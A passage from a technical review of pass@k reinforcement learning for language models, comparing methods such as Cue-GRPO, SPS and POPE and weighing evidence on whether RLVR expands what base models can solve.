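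The formula applies the same division to wrong answers, which seems like a mistake. If three wrong answers share a method, each gets an advantage of −0.58, while a wrong answer with an unusual method gets −1.00. This penalizes rare failed attempts the most, but a training method for encouraging exploration should probably penalize them the least. Dividing every advantage by at least 1 also makes the updates smaller, and in Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, smaller updates alone preserved much of the coverage that GRPO lost.

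Still, the reported gains are fairly consistent. Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all k up to 256 on the two AIME exams. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.2% before training, 27.3% after GRPO and 33.5% after their method. On the math questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, their method only matched the untrained model's 29.1%, while GRPO lowered the score to 27.3%.

Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, found that using a judge with 32 billion parameters made training 62% slower. Their alternative, Cue-GRPO, makes it only 6% slower. It scans each correct answer for 27 kinds of textual cue, such as a binomial symbol or the words "Case 1", and groups answers with similar cues. These cues are only a rough guide to method, since two answers can both contain "Case 1" but solve the problem differently.

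Cue-GRPO leaves the advantages of wrong answers unchanged and multiplies those of correct answers so that rare groups count for more. For groups of four, two and one correct answers, the multipliers are 0.67, 1.16 and 2.02, which average 1 over the seven answers. A final step adds 0.38 to each so that the smallest is 1.05, which gives 1.05, 1.54 and 2.40 and an average of 1.38, unless a separate rule for outliers resets the single answer. Correct answers therefore get 38% more total credit than under GRPO, while the penalties stay the same. Comparing Cue-GRPO with a GRPO run whose positive advantages are raised by 38% would show how much of the benefit comes from favoring rare answers.

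Cao and colleagues report that Cue-GRPO did best of their methods on 90 AIME problems, with its advantage mainly at large numbers of attempts. On 200 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, their version of the judge-based method did better, with an average pass@k up to 128 attempts of 24.4%, compared with 23.1% for Cue-GRPO and 22.3% for GRPO. Their main training runs used one seed, so differences this small need to be replicated.

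Diversity-aware reward adjustment (DRA), a related approach, lowers the weight of answers that resemble others in the group. It depends on how well its similarity measure captures the ideas in the answers. Hu and colleagues warn that embeddings, the numerical summaries models make of a text, can be far apart even when two answers present the same method.

### Moving probability away from the favourite answer

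Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that penalties for wrong answers can reduce variety on their own. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step penalizes the third. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses more than half of its probability to the first, even though the step didn't penalize it.

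Huo and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. PKPO avoids it because its preferred baseline doesn't penalize wrong answers, which could partly explain PKPO's lead on ARC-AGI-1.

SPS (steering probability squeezing) alternates ordinary GRPO with short stages in which the model learns to imitate some of its own earlier answers, preferably ones it considered unlikely. Many of these answers are wrong. The aim is to move probability back to neglected regions, with no outside solutions involved. Averaged over five competition exams of 30 problems each, pass@128 in percent was:

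| Training problems | 1.5B model, GRPO | 1.5B model, SPS | 7B model, GRPO | 7B model, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.7 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| 5,000 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| 10,000 | 37.3 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 51.3 |

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which scored 40.0% before training, lost coverage under GRPO and gained some under SPS. The larger model shows no clear pattern. SPS scored below GRPO in six of the 30 comparisons behind these averages, although Huo and colleagues write that it consistently beats all the other methods. With 5,000 training problems, the 7B model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 8.9% with SPS and 17.4% with GRPO.

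The imitation stage reportedly takes four steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of the rate used for GRPO. With an optimizer such as Adam, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate, the four steps together would move the weights less than 1% as far as a single GRPO step. Either the reported rate is a misprint or something other than imitation produced the gains.

### Changing the problems instead

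Changing the training problems can also produce more varied attempts. Transformation-augmented GRPO, from Le and colleagues, rewords the problems, and SvS generates new variants of them. A model's success rate often depends on the wording, so a new version can give an all-wrong group a correct answer to learn from. Suppose the success rate is 0.01 for the original wording and 0.10 for another. Eight attempts at the original include a correct answer 8% of the time, while four attempts at each version do so 37% of the time.

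Pass@k rewards cannot do this, because they only reweight answers that the model has already sampled. Rewording problems doesn't change the advantage formula, so a training run can combine it with pass@k rewards. The risk is that a reworded problem has a different correct answer but keeps the old answer key. The checker will then reward wrong answers, and on a hard problem a pass@k formula gives such a false success a large weight.

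## When single-attempt accuracy falls or hard problems stay unsolved

Pass@k training can raise pass@k and still leave a worse model. Pass@1 may fall, the hardest problems may stay unsolved, or the new successes may be guesses. If pass@1 is lower than in a GRPO run, single-attempt accuracy may simply have risen more slowly, but the updates are making single answers worse if pass@1 drops below the starting model's.

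### How helping one problem hurts another

On any single problem, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, February 2026) explains how pass@k training can still lower pass@1. All problems share the model's parameters, so a step that raises the success probability p on a hard problem can lower it on an easy one. In ordinary training, the easy problem's own gradient counteracts this drop. Pass@k training multiplies each problem's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is close to zero for easy problems, so little counteracts it.

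The paper's smallest example has two problems, each with two possible answers. The inputs are nearly identical, (1, −0.1) for the easy problem and (1, 0.1) for the hard one, but the correct answers are opposite. The model has two parameters, which it multiplies by the inputs to choose an answer. At the start, it is more likely to give the easy problem's correct answer to both problems, so its probability of being correct is about 0.86 on the easy problem and 0.10 on the hard one. The gradients of these two probabilities point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98.

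For k = 10, the easy problem gets a weight of about 0.0000002 and the hard one about 3.9. One gradient step with a step size of 5 gives:

| | Start | After a pass@10 step | After a pass@1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, easy problem | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| p, hard problem | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Average pass@10 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The easy problem loses 14 points of single-attempt accuracy, but its success rate at ten attempts barely changes. The pass@1 step, in turn, slightly lowers success at ten attempts. Neither conflict has to last, because the model would solve both problems if its second number were large enough.

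For the general condition, define a problem's agreement as the inner product of its gradient ∇p with the gradient of average pass@1. Agreement is positive if a small step that helps the problem also raises average pass@1, and negative if it lowers it. The pass@k and pass@1 gradients conflict exactly when the average of

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × agreement

over all problems is negative. A small enough pass@k step then lowers pass@1. With equal weights, the average agreement is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, so it cannot be negative. A conflict therefore requires some problems with negative agreement, and these must get enough of the weight.

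In the example, agreement is +0.0021 for the easy problem and −0.0013 for the hard one. The pass@10 weights change the average from positive to −0.0026, and even the pass@2 weights make it negative. Barakat and colleagues prove that a conflict must appear above some value of k if the problems with clearly negative agreement are all harder than the rest. If those problems are easy, a larger k reduces their influence.

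### Evidence from language models

Barakat and colleagues first measured agreement on MATH problems, using 7B and 8B models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. For the 8B model, they kept 86 problems with p below 0.10 and 464 with p above 0.85. Average agreement was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. The sign changed in the same way for the 7B model.

This was a severe test. It left out every problem of medium difficulty, and the reported weights imply k = 32. The gradients also covered only the model's final hidden layer.

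The stronger evidence comes from actual pass@8 training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct five times, each time on 2,000 MATH problems, and drew 32 answers to each of 500 held-out problems:

| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
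| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.7, each with a 95% confidence interval of about half a point either way. The fall is real, and the negative cosine fits interference as the explanation. But greater randomness in the answers could also lower pass@1 and raise pass@8, and there was no pass@1 run of the same length for comparison. Interference may explain only part of the change.

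Conflicts between problems do not necessarily lower single-attempt accuracy. On HumanEval, 5.6% of problem pairs had opposing gradients for a 1.5B coding model. In the most strongly opposed pair, the model had solved both problems on every attempt, and pass@k training gives such problems almost no weight. The measured opposition may also be mostly noise, since the success rate has little room to change on a problem the model always solves.

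Chen, Qin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise along with pass@k in their maze experiments and concluded that the two targets share a similar direction. Both results can be right, because a skill that solves hard mazes probably helps with easy ones too, while a mixed set of mathematics problems gives the two targets more chances to conflict.

Splitting the held-out problems by the starting model's success rate and tracking pass@1 separately for each part can reveal signs of interference. If pass@1 falls on easy problems while rising on hard ones, the next test is to continue training briefly from the same checkpoint without the hard problems. If the decline stops, updates from the hard problems were probably causing it.

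The simplest remedy is to lower k. Mixing in pass@1 advantages or returning to pass@1 training also restores the easy problems' influence. Barakat and colleagues suggest three other remedies, which they have not tested: capping the pass@k weights, reducing the weight of problems with negative agreement, and removing the part of each update that opposes the pass@1 gradient.

In the two-problem example, a minimum weight of about 2.5 for the easy problem would stop the conflict. Removing the opposing part of the update would also stop it and keep about 40% of the initial gain in pass@10. A cap would not be enough, because even if it cut the hard problem's weight from 3.9 to 1, that would still be millions of times the easy problem's weight.

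### When solved problems stop producing updates

Solved problems can also slip because pass@k training stops correcting them. Under MaxPO and the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues, a group produces no update once fewer than k of its answers are wrong. For groups of 16, the share lost in this way (GRPO is the case k = 1) is:

| Success probability p | GRPO | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 1% | 40% |
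| 0.7 | 0.3% | 25% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 93% | over 99% |

At p = 0.7, the model still fails 30% of single attempts, but with pass@8 training it learns from only 7% of the groups. If updates on other problems lower p from 0.95 to 0.70 on one problem, its pass@1 drops by 25 points, while pass@8, the training target, stays above 99.9%.

Larger groups make exact zeros rarer but do not strengthen the average signal. The signal is weak because the pass@8 weight at p = 0.7 is only 0.0017, compared with 1 under RLOO. The remedy is a smaller k or some pass@1 training.

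Ordinary GRPO also lowers accuracy on some problems. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) compares GRPO with ReMind, which adds a review mechanism, on 700 validation problems for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. Each model answered every problem 64 times. Accuracy was below the base model's on 13.0% of the problems after GRPO and on 10.0% after ReMind. The base model solved 292 problems in at least one but no more than half of its attempts. Of these, the model trained with GRPO never solved 32, and the model trained with ReMind never solved 20.

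Chance inflates these counts, because a model that solves a problem with probability 1/64 fails all 64 attempts 36% of the time. The difference of 12 lost problems is therefore only moderate evidence that review helps. But pass@k training gives solved problems even less signal than GRPO does, so review may be more useful with it.

Training only on hard problems removes all signal from easy ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' long runs, this caused forgetting that lowered both pass@1 and overall pass@k.

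In a pass@k run, it helps to log groups with no correct answers separately from groups with too many. Both have zero advantages, but they need different remedies. A single count of "groups without an update" could rise because the model has learned the training set or because it is stuck.

### Why pass@k rewards cannot start from zero

If all n answers to a problem are wrong, PKPO, MaxPO and the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues give every answer an advantage of 0, as RLOO and GRPO do. The best reward in every subset is 0, so PKPO's term for each answer, (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, 0, k − 1), is 0, and so are its baselines. The two averages that MaxPO compares are also 0. Changing k changes the weight of a success but doesn't make the first success more likely.

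At p = 0.0001, a group of eight contains a correct answer about once in 1,250 visits. A group of 64 contains one about once in 157 visits, but the first success takes roughly 10,000 samples either way. By then, updates on other problems may have changed p.

A model may fail a problem because it runs out of tokens before it can answer, so it helps to check for this before treating the problem as too hard. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) let answers run to 32,000 tokens for this reason and counted a problem as hard only if all 128 attempts failed. Even 128 failures don't prove that the success probability p is zero, since a model with p = 0.023 would fail every attempt about 5% of the time.

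In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on hard problems with eight answers per problem. Neither an entropy bonus nor a looser clip made more problems solvable, and both raised entropy sharply. The rewards were then replaced with PKPO's subset rewards. As k increased, the model solved fewer of the hard problems and its average reward fell.

Part of their explanation is that a pass@k reward cannot help with a problem that has no successes. They also argue that it slows learning from rare successes, because wrong answers share the reward and the gap between right and wrong answers narrows. But the size of this gap depends on k. With one success in eight, the gap is 0.125 for k = 1, 0.29 for k = 4, 0.125 again for k = 7 and 0 for k = 8. It narrows only when k is close to the group size, so the second argument doesn't explain a decline at small k.

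Qu and colleagues also describe feeding the subset rewards into standard training without PKPO's baselines. Their result is a good reason for caution about problems near p = 0, but it is a weaker test of the version of PKPO that Walder and Karkhanis recommend. That version's progress on ARC-AGI-1 came from easy puzzles, where the model could find some correct answers to reinforce.

### Starting from part of a solution

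Qu and colleagues propose giving the model the beginning of a correct solution. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), works as follows:

1. Take a written solution to each hard problem and try beginnings of several lengths.
2. Keep the shortest one from which the base model reaches a correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
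3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems.

The model writes the rest of the solution itself and never trains to imitate the given part. If guidance raises p from 0.0001 to 0.05, the share of eight-answer groups with at least one correct answer rises from 0.08% to 34%, which is enough for training to begin.

The results for the hard training problems and for HMMT 2025, a separate mathematics competition, were, in percent:

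| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| 256 hard, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

No scored attempt included guidance. Ordinary training on the hard set raised pass@16 on those problems by 25 points, and guidance added about ten more. The base model could therefore already solve many of these problems, but only rarely.

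The model could also have memorized final answers that it first reached with guidance, which makes the hard-set scores difficult to interpret. The improvement on HMMT is better evidence that it learned something more general.

Adding easy problems without guidance cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and neglects the others. Some of the drop may simply come from training on hard problems less often. If all problems were sampled equally often, the hard ones made up only 20% of the mixture, and adding their guided versions would have raised that to 34%.

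Qu and colleagues think that practice with a hint still helps when the hint is gone because the model often goes back over earlier steps during guided attempts, and so passes through ideas that it could also reach unaided. They tested this by telling the model not to restate any of the given solution. It solved more guided problems but fewer unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

Fine-tuning directly on the full written solutions worked much worse. It left the model at 2.0% pass@1 and 12.4% pass@16 on the hard set, and lowered its HMMT pass@1 to 24.5%.

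### When the model lacks a fact

Imitation can still be the right remedy when the model lacks knowledge. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical calculations from patient notes. Across seven categories, the base model's pass@12 on the training problems correlated strongly with the later gain from GRPO (R² = 0.91), although that is only seven data points.

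The model's pass@12 on drug dose conversion was 3.4%. Its accuracy in that category was 7.5% both before training and after reinforcement learning alone. Training first on about 2,000 worked examples covering all the categories raised accuracy to 75%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80%. Nearly all the improvement came from the examples, presumably because they supplied conversion rules that the model had not learned and was unlikely to produce by sampling.

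Rewording the problem is worth trying if neither worked solutions nor examples are available. When Le and colleagues added three new wordings of each question, the share of groups with identical rewards fell by 18.6% for a 1.7B base model and by 13.8% for a 4B one. However, these groups had 32 answers instead of eight, which would make identical rewards less common even without new wordings. For example, if each answer has a 2% chance of being correct (p = 0.02), all the answers are wrong in 85% of groups of eight and 52% of groups of 32.

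### When a pass@k reward pays for guessing

If a question has few possible answers, a model can raise pass@k by spreading its guesses. Suppose it cannot tell ten four-option questions apart. Option A is correct on seven of them, and B, C and D are correct on one each. Always choosing A gives 70% at any number of attempts. The best policy for pass@4 chooses A about 55% of the time and each other option about 15% of the time:

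| Policy | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 with a wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Best for pass@4 | 43% | 81% | 52% |

The second policy is no better at working out which option is correct. A user who can check four answers benefits from it, but could also be right every time by trying all four options.

A quick test, suggested by the last column, is to score the same samples again with a randomly chosen wrong option as the "correct" answer to each question. Better reasoning should raise the score with the real key and lower it with the false one. Here both scores rise, and the score with the false key rises far more. Another test is to remove the options, ask for the answer directly, and see whether the gain in pass@k remains.

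Guessing also makes pass@k a less reliable test of whether the model knows enough to start reinforcement learning. On a yes/no question, random guessing gives a pass@12 of 99.98%, so a high score would not show that the model can skip the worked examples.

To find lucky guesses in open-ended mathematics, *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from different points in the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A sudden rise near the end (a late spike) suggests that the earlier steps did little to produce the answer. Flagging these samples showed that guesses can greatly inflate pass@k on AIME 2025. A late spike can also come from a real insight in the last step, so it is a reason to read the solution but doesn't prove that the model guessed.

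*INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons because models can guess the answers. Both papers address evaluation, and neither measures whether training on a pass@k reward makes a model guess more. A simple experiment would be to train one model for pass@1 and another for pass@4 on the same multiple-choice questions, then score both with the real and false answer keys.

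Until such results exist, the safest choice is to turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before pass@k training. Where that isn't possible, the code can use k = 1 for those questions and a larger k for the rest, because it computes advantages separately for each group.

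## Judging whether training added reasoning ability

Researchers have disputed since April 2025 whether RLVR gives a model reasoning ability that its base model lacked. That month, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly does not, and that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Their main evidence is pass@k at large k, so much of the dispute is about what pass@k can prove.

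### The evidence that RLVR reweights the base model

Most of the trained models in the comparison came from other groups. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which are known for high AIME scores. They also tested two coding models and one that solves geometry problems from diagrams. Each trained model and its starting model were given the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6. Each model generated 128 answers per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 exams.

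The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points. The starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same on coding and diagram problems, although the starting models there had already had instruction tuning or similar training.

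Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, which let them follow coverage during a run (in percent):

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
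| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. The later steps mostly fitted the model to problems it had already seen, which reduced its coverage of new ones.

Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms fits their general claim less well than their published curves do. On MATH-500 at 256 attempts, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++, another algorithm without a value model, also scored above it on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. Those margins amount to a few problems, but they show that the base model does not always overtake the trained models within 256 attempts.

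Zhou's 2026 runs may not be independent evidence for the pattern, though they seem to confirm it with the same base model and benchmarks. The first of the three GRPO runs scored 25.1% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and 74.4% and 97.2% on MATH-500. All four scores match Yue and colleagues' scores at step 150 to one decimal place, although Zhou reports 1,000 updates with twice as many problems in each. Separate runs of such different lengths would be very unlikely to agree this closely. Zhou describes every figure as a direct measurement and does not explain the match.

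Averages can hide problems that only the trained model solves, so Yue and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

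Yue and colleagues next tested whether the base model would write the same solutions as the trained model. They sampled 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems and measured each answer's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own most typical answers. They conclude that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning paths.

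The perplexity test is too coarse to support that conclusion. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one decisive step barely affects it. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on a step that the base model takes once in 10,000 attempts. That step raises the perplexity by less than 2%, even though the base model would almost never write the solution.

Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that a network of that size can exceed the base model's pass@k. But the distilled model learned from a stronger model's full solutions and the RLVR model only from right-or-wrong verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show which training method would do better with the same information.

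Yue and colleagues suspect that the limit comes from insufficient exploration. In games such as Go, a program can find new strategies starting from random play. The space of possible texts is far larger, so a language model gets rewards only by staying close to what pretraining made likely, and training then reinforces those familiar answers. The researchers suggest that better exploration methods and tasks with several turns of feedback might overcome the limit.

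### Lucky guesses

One objection is that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score, especially on AIME, where guessing random integers would score well with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, meaning those it got right at least once but in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning on 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

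For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer correctly without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning on five out of six, excluding a seventh they found ambiguous. The trained model had valid reasoning on four out of six.

The rare successes on GSM8K are therefore mostly real, and neither model seems to guess much more than the other. Guessing matters most on AIME, but six problems are too few to measure how much it contributes there. The coding results are better evidence against the objection because lucky guesses are rare in coding.

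In 2025, Wen and others proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the evaluation takes the reasoning into account.

CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound, can reverse the ranking given by ordinary pass@k. Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly in 1% of attempts, always through faulty reasoning, while the trained model does so in 0.5%, always through sound reasoning. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 92% on ordinary pass@k and the trained model scores 72%. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model still scores 72%, but the base model scores zero.

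Checking the reasoning requires a judge, however, and its errors add up over many attempts. If the judge accepts one faulty chain in 20, the base model in this example gets credit for 0.05% of its attempts, which gives it a pass@k score of 40% at k = 1,024. A low error rate per answer is therefore not enough at large k, and the judge needs testing on cases where faulty reasoning leads to the right answer.

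### Longer training and the choice of k

Another objection is that Yue and colleagues studied runs that were too short or too narrow. Liu and others argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite it as support for long, carefully controlled training. The run whose coverage fell between steps 150 and 450 went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. Its falling coverage seems to contradict *ProRL*, but it doesn't predict the result of a long run on new and varied problems.

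Yue and colleagues did test several simple changes to the short runs:

- Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook. (This run lasted only 220 steps.)
- Adding a weak penalty for drifting left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Plyusov and colleagues found that a drift penalty raised coverage, so its effect seems to depend on the setup.
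- Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, until its answers had the same entropy as the base model's, closed only part of the gap.

The last test matters for comparing models because it suggests that the lost coverage is not only due to the trained model sampling with too little randomness.

The theoretical argument for a limit on what training can add is that training can only reinforce answers the model has sampled. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al., 2025) makes an argument of this kind. The limit is hard to escape on a single problem. If the correct solution has a probability of one in a billion, no realistic training run will reward it.

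The limit is looser when training covers many problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on easier, related problems could raise the probability of solving a hard one from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and training could then begin to reinforce correct solutions to it directly. The base model's probabilities therefore limit what training can reward at the start more strictly than what the model can solve at the end. How far this transfer goes has to be measured.

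Another objection is practical, since almost nobody makes 1,024 attempts at a question. For a user with a single attempt, the rise on MATH-500 from 34.5% to 74.4% is a gain in ability in the ordinary sense. Yue and colleagues accept that practical usefulness is a separate matter and use pass@k only to find which problems a model can solve. They also acknowledge that with a large enough k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so which problems count as solvable depends on the number of attempts chosen.

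### A curriculum with a teacher

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a training method that does raise pass@256 above the base model's. It runs in three rounds, each with three stages:

1. The current model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, with three random seeds. The number of attempts before the first success gives the problem's difficulty.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of the hardest problems. Some of these take the model more than 32 attempts, and others it fails every time. The model learns to imitate the solutions.
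3. GRPO training continues on a chosen range of difficulties.

The imitation stage is meant to produce the first successes on problems where GRPO would otherwise see only failures. Cai and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The pass@256 columns below average the three benchmarks (in percent):

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1, base | pass@256, base | pass@256, ordinary RLVR | pass@256, curriculum |
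|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also counted 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, and the final models solved 226 of them. Their totals imply only 38 cases in which a base model solved a problem that the final model failed. Resampling an unchanged model would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so chance cannot explain the difference.

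The base scores are harder to trust. The DeepSeek model in the last row learned from R1's long solutions, yet it solves only 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 49.8%. Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.7% here but 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues do not explain these low scores. Perhaps many answers hit the token limit or ended in a format the checker could not read.

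If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish and format an answer. The teacher has to put every final answer in a box, so its solutions would teach this. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B by 14 points, which fits this explanation. But the average gain from the curriculum is still 8.7 points when the two Qwen3-based models are excluded.

Some of the figures also conflict. The main results give Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH-500 after the curriculum, but the full pass@k curve gives it a pass@1 of 46.1% and a pass@2 of 63.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the problem-level count is 86. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, although all five models show one.

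Even if taken at face value, the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone extends coverage. Each model also imitated between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total, a strikingly small number, and imitating a stronger model was the method that raised the whole curve in Yue and colleagues' comparison. Cai and colleagues compare the full method only with the base models and ordinary RLVR. Two further runs would help separate the effects of its parts: one with the teacher's solutions but no GRPO, and one with the same choice of problems but no teacher.

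### Agents that search for information

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested the suggestion that training over several turns might break the limit. Its April 2026 experiments measure pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use a tool at most T times. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

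The second number matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director. The model has to search for the film to find the director's name, then search for that name. More attempts with only one search each should not make up for the missing second search.

On 100 questions of this type, the untrained model solved 3 within 64 attempts when it could not search, 67 with one search and 76 with two. Many of the questions evidently did not need both searches.

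Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways on the same 200 questions. One version learned with GRPO from right-or-wrong rewards, using groups of eight. The other imitated expert searches constructed from the dataset's notes on where the answers are. Each version then made 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions. The number of problems solved at least once, out of 100 of each kind:

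| Test problems | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the linked questions, GRPO gained five problems and lost one relative to the untrained model. With one attempt it scored 33.5%, behind the untrained model's 36.3%, but it moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the untrained model starts behind and overtakes the trained one as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's capability.

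A net gain of four problems from a single training run is weak evidence for that conclusion. If training made no difference, and the six problems that only one of the two models solved were split by chance, GRPO would get at least five of them 11% of the time. At step 850 of 1,000, the GRPO model had solved 78 linked questions, only one more than the untrained model.

The mathematics row is another indication of how large the noise is. The imitation model had trained only on search questions, but it solved every problem the untrained model solved, plus five more. Differences of this size can evidently appear even where training isn't expected to help.

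The contrast between GRPO and imitation is better supported. On linked questions, GRPO solved nine problems that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved one that GRPO missed. A split this favorable to GRPO would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The imitation model's searches had also become much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for GRPO. Imitation can therefore reduce coverage too, at least when the examples are few and follow a fixed template.

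Zhai and colleagues attribute GRPO's gain to reweighting, the same process that Yue and colleagues describe. They say training makes the model use strategies it already had more often, especially ways of using the information it finds. On the five newly solved questions, the untrained model usually found the linking name but failed to use it properly. This explanation conflicts with their definition of an expanded capability, which requires solving a problem that the untrained model could not solve in any number of attempts. If training only made an existing strategy more common, the untrained model already had some chance of solving these questions.

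### Three meanings of "new ability"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" in different senses:

- **Newly sampled.** The base model fails on every attempt within a fixed budget, and the trained model succeeds at least once.
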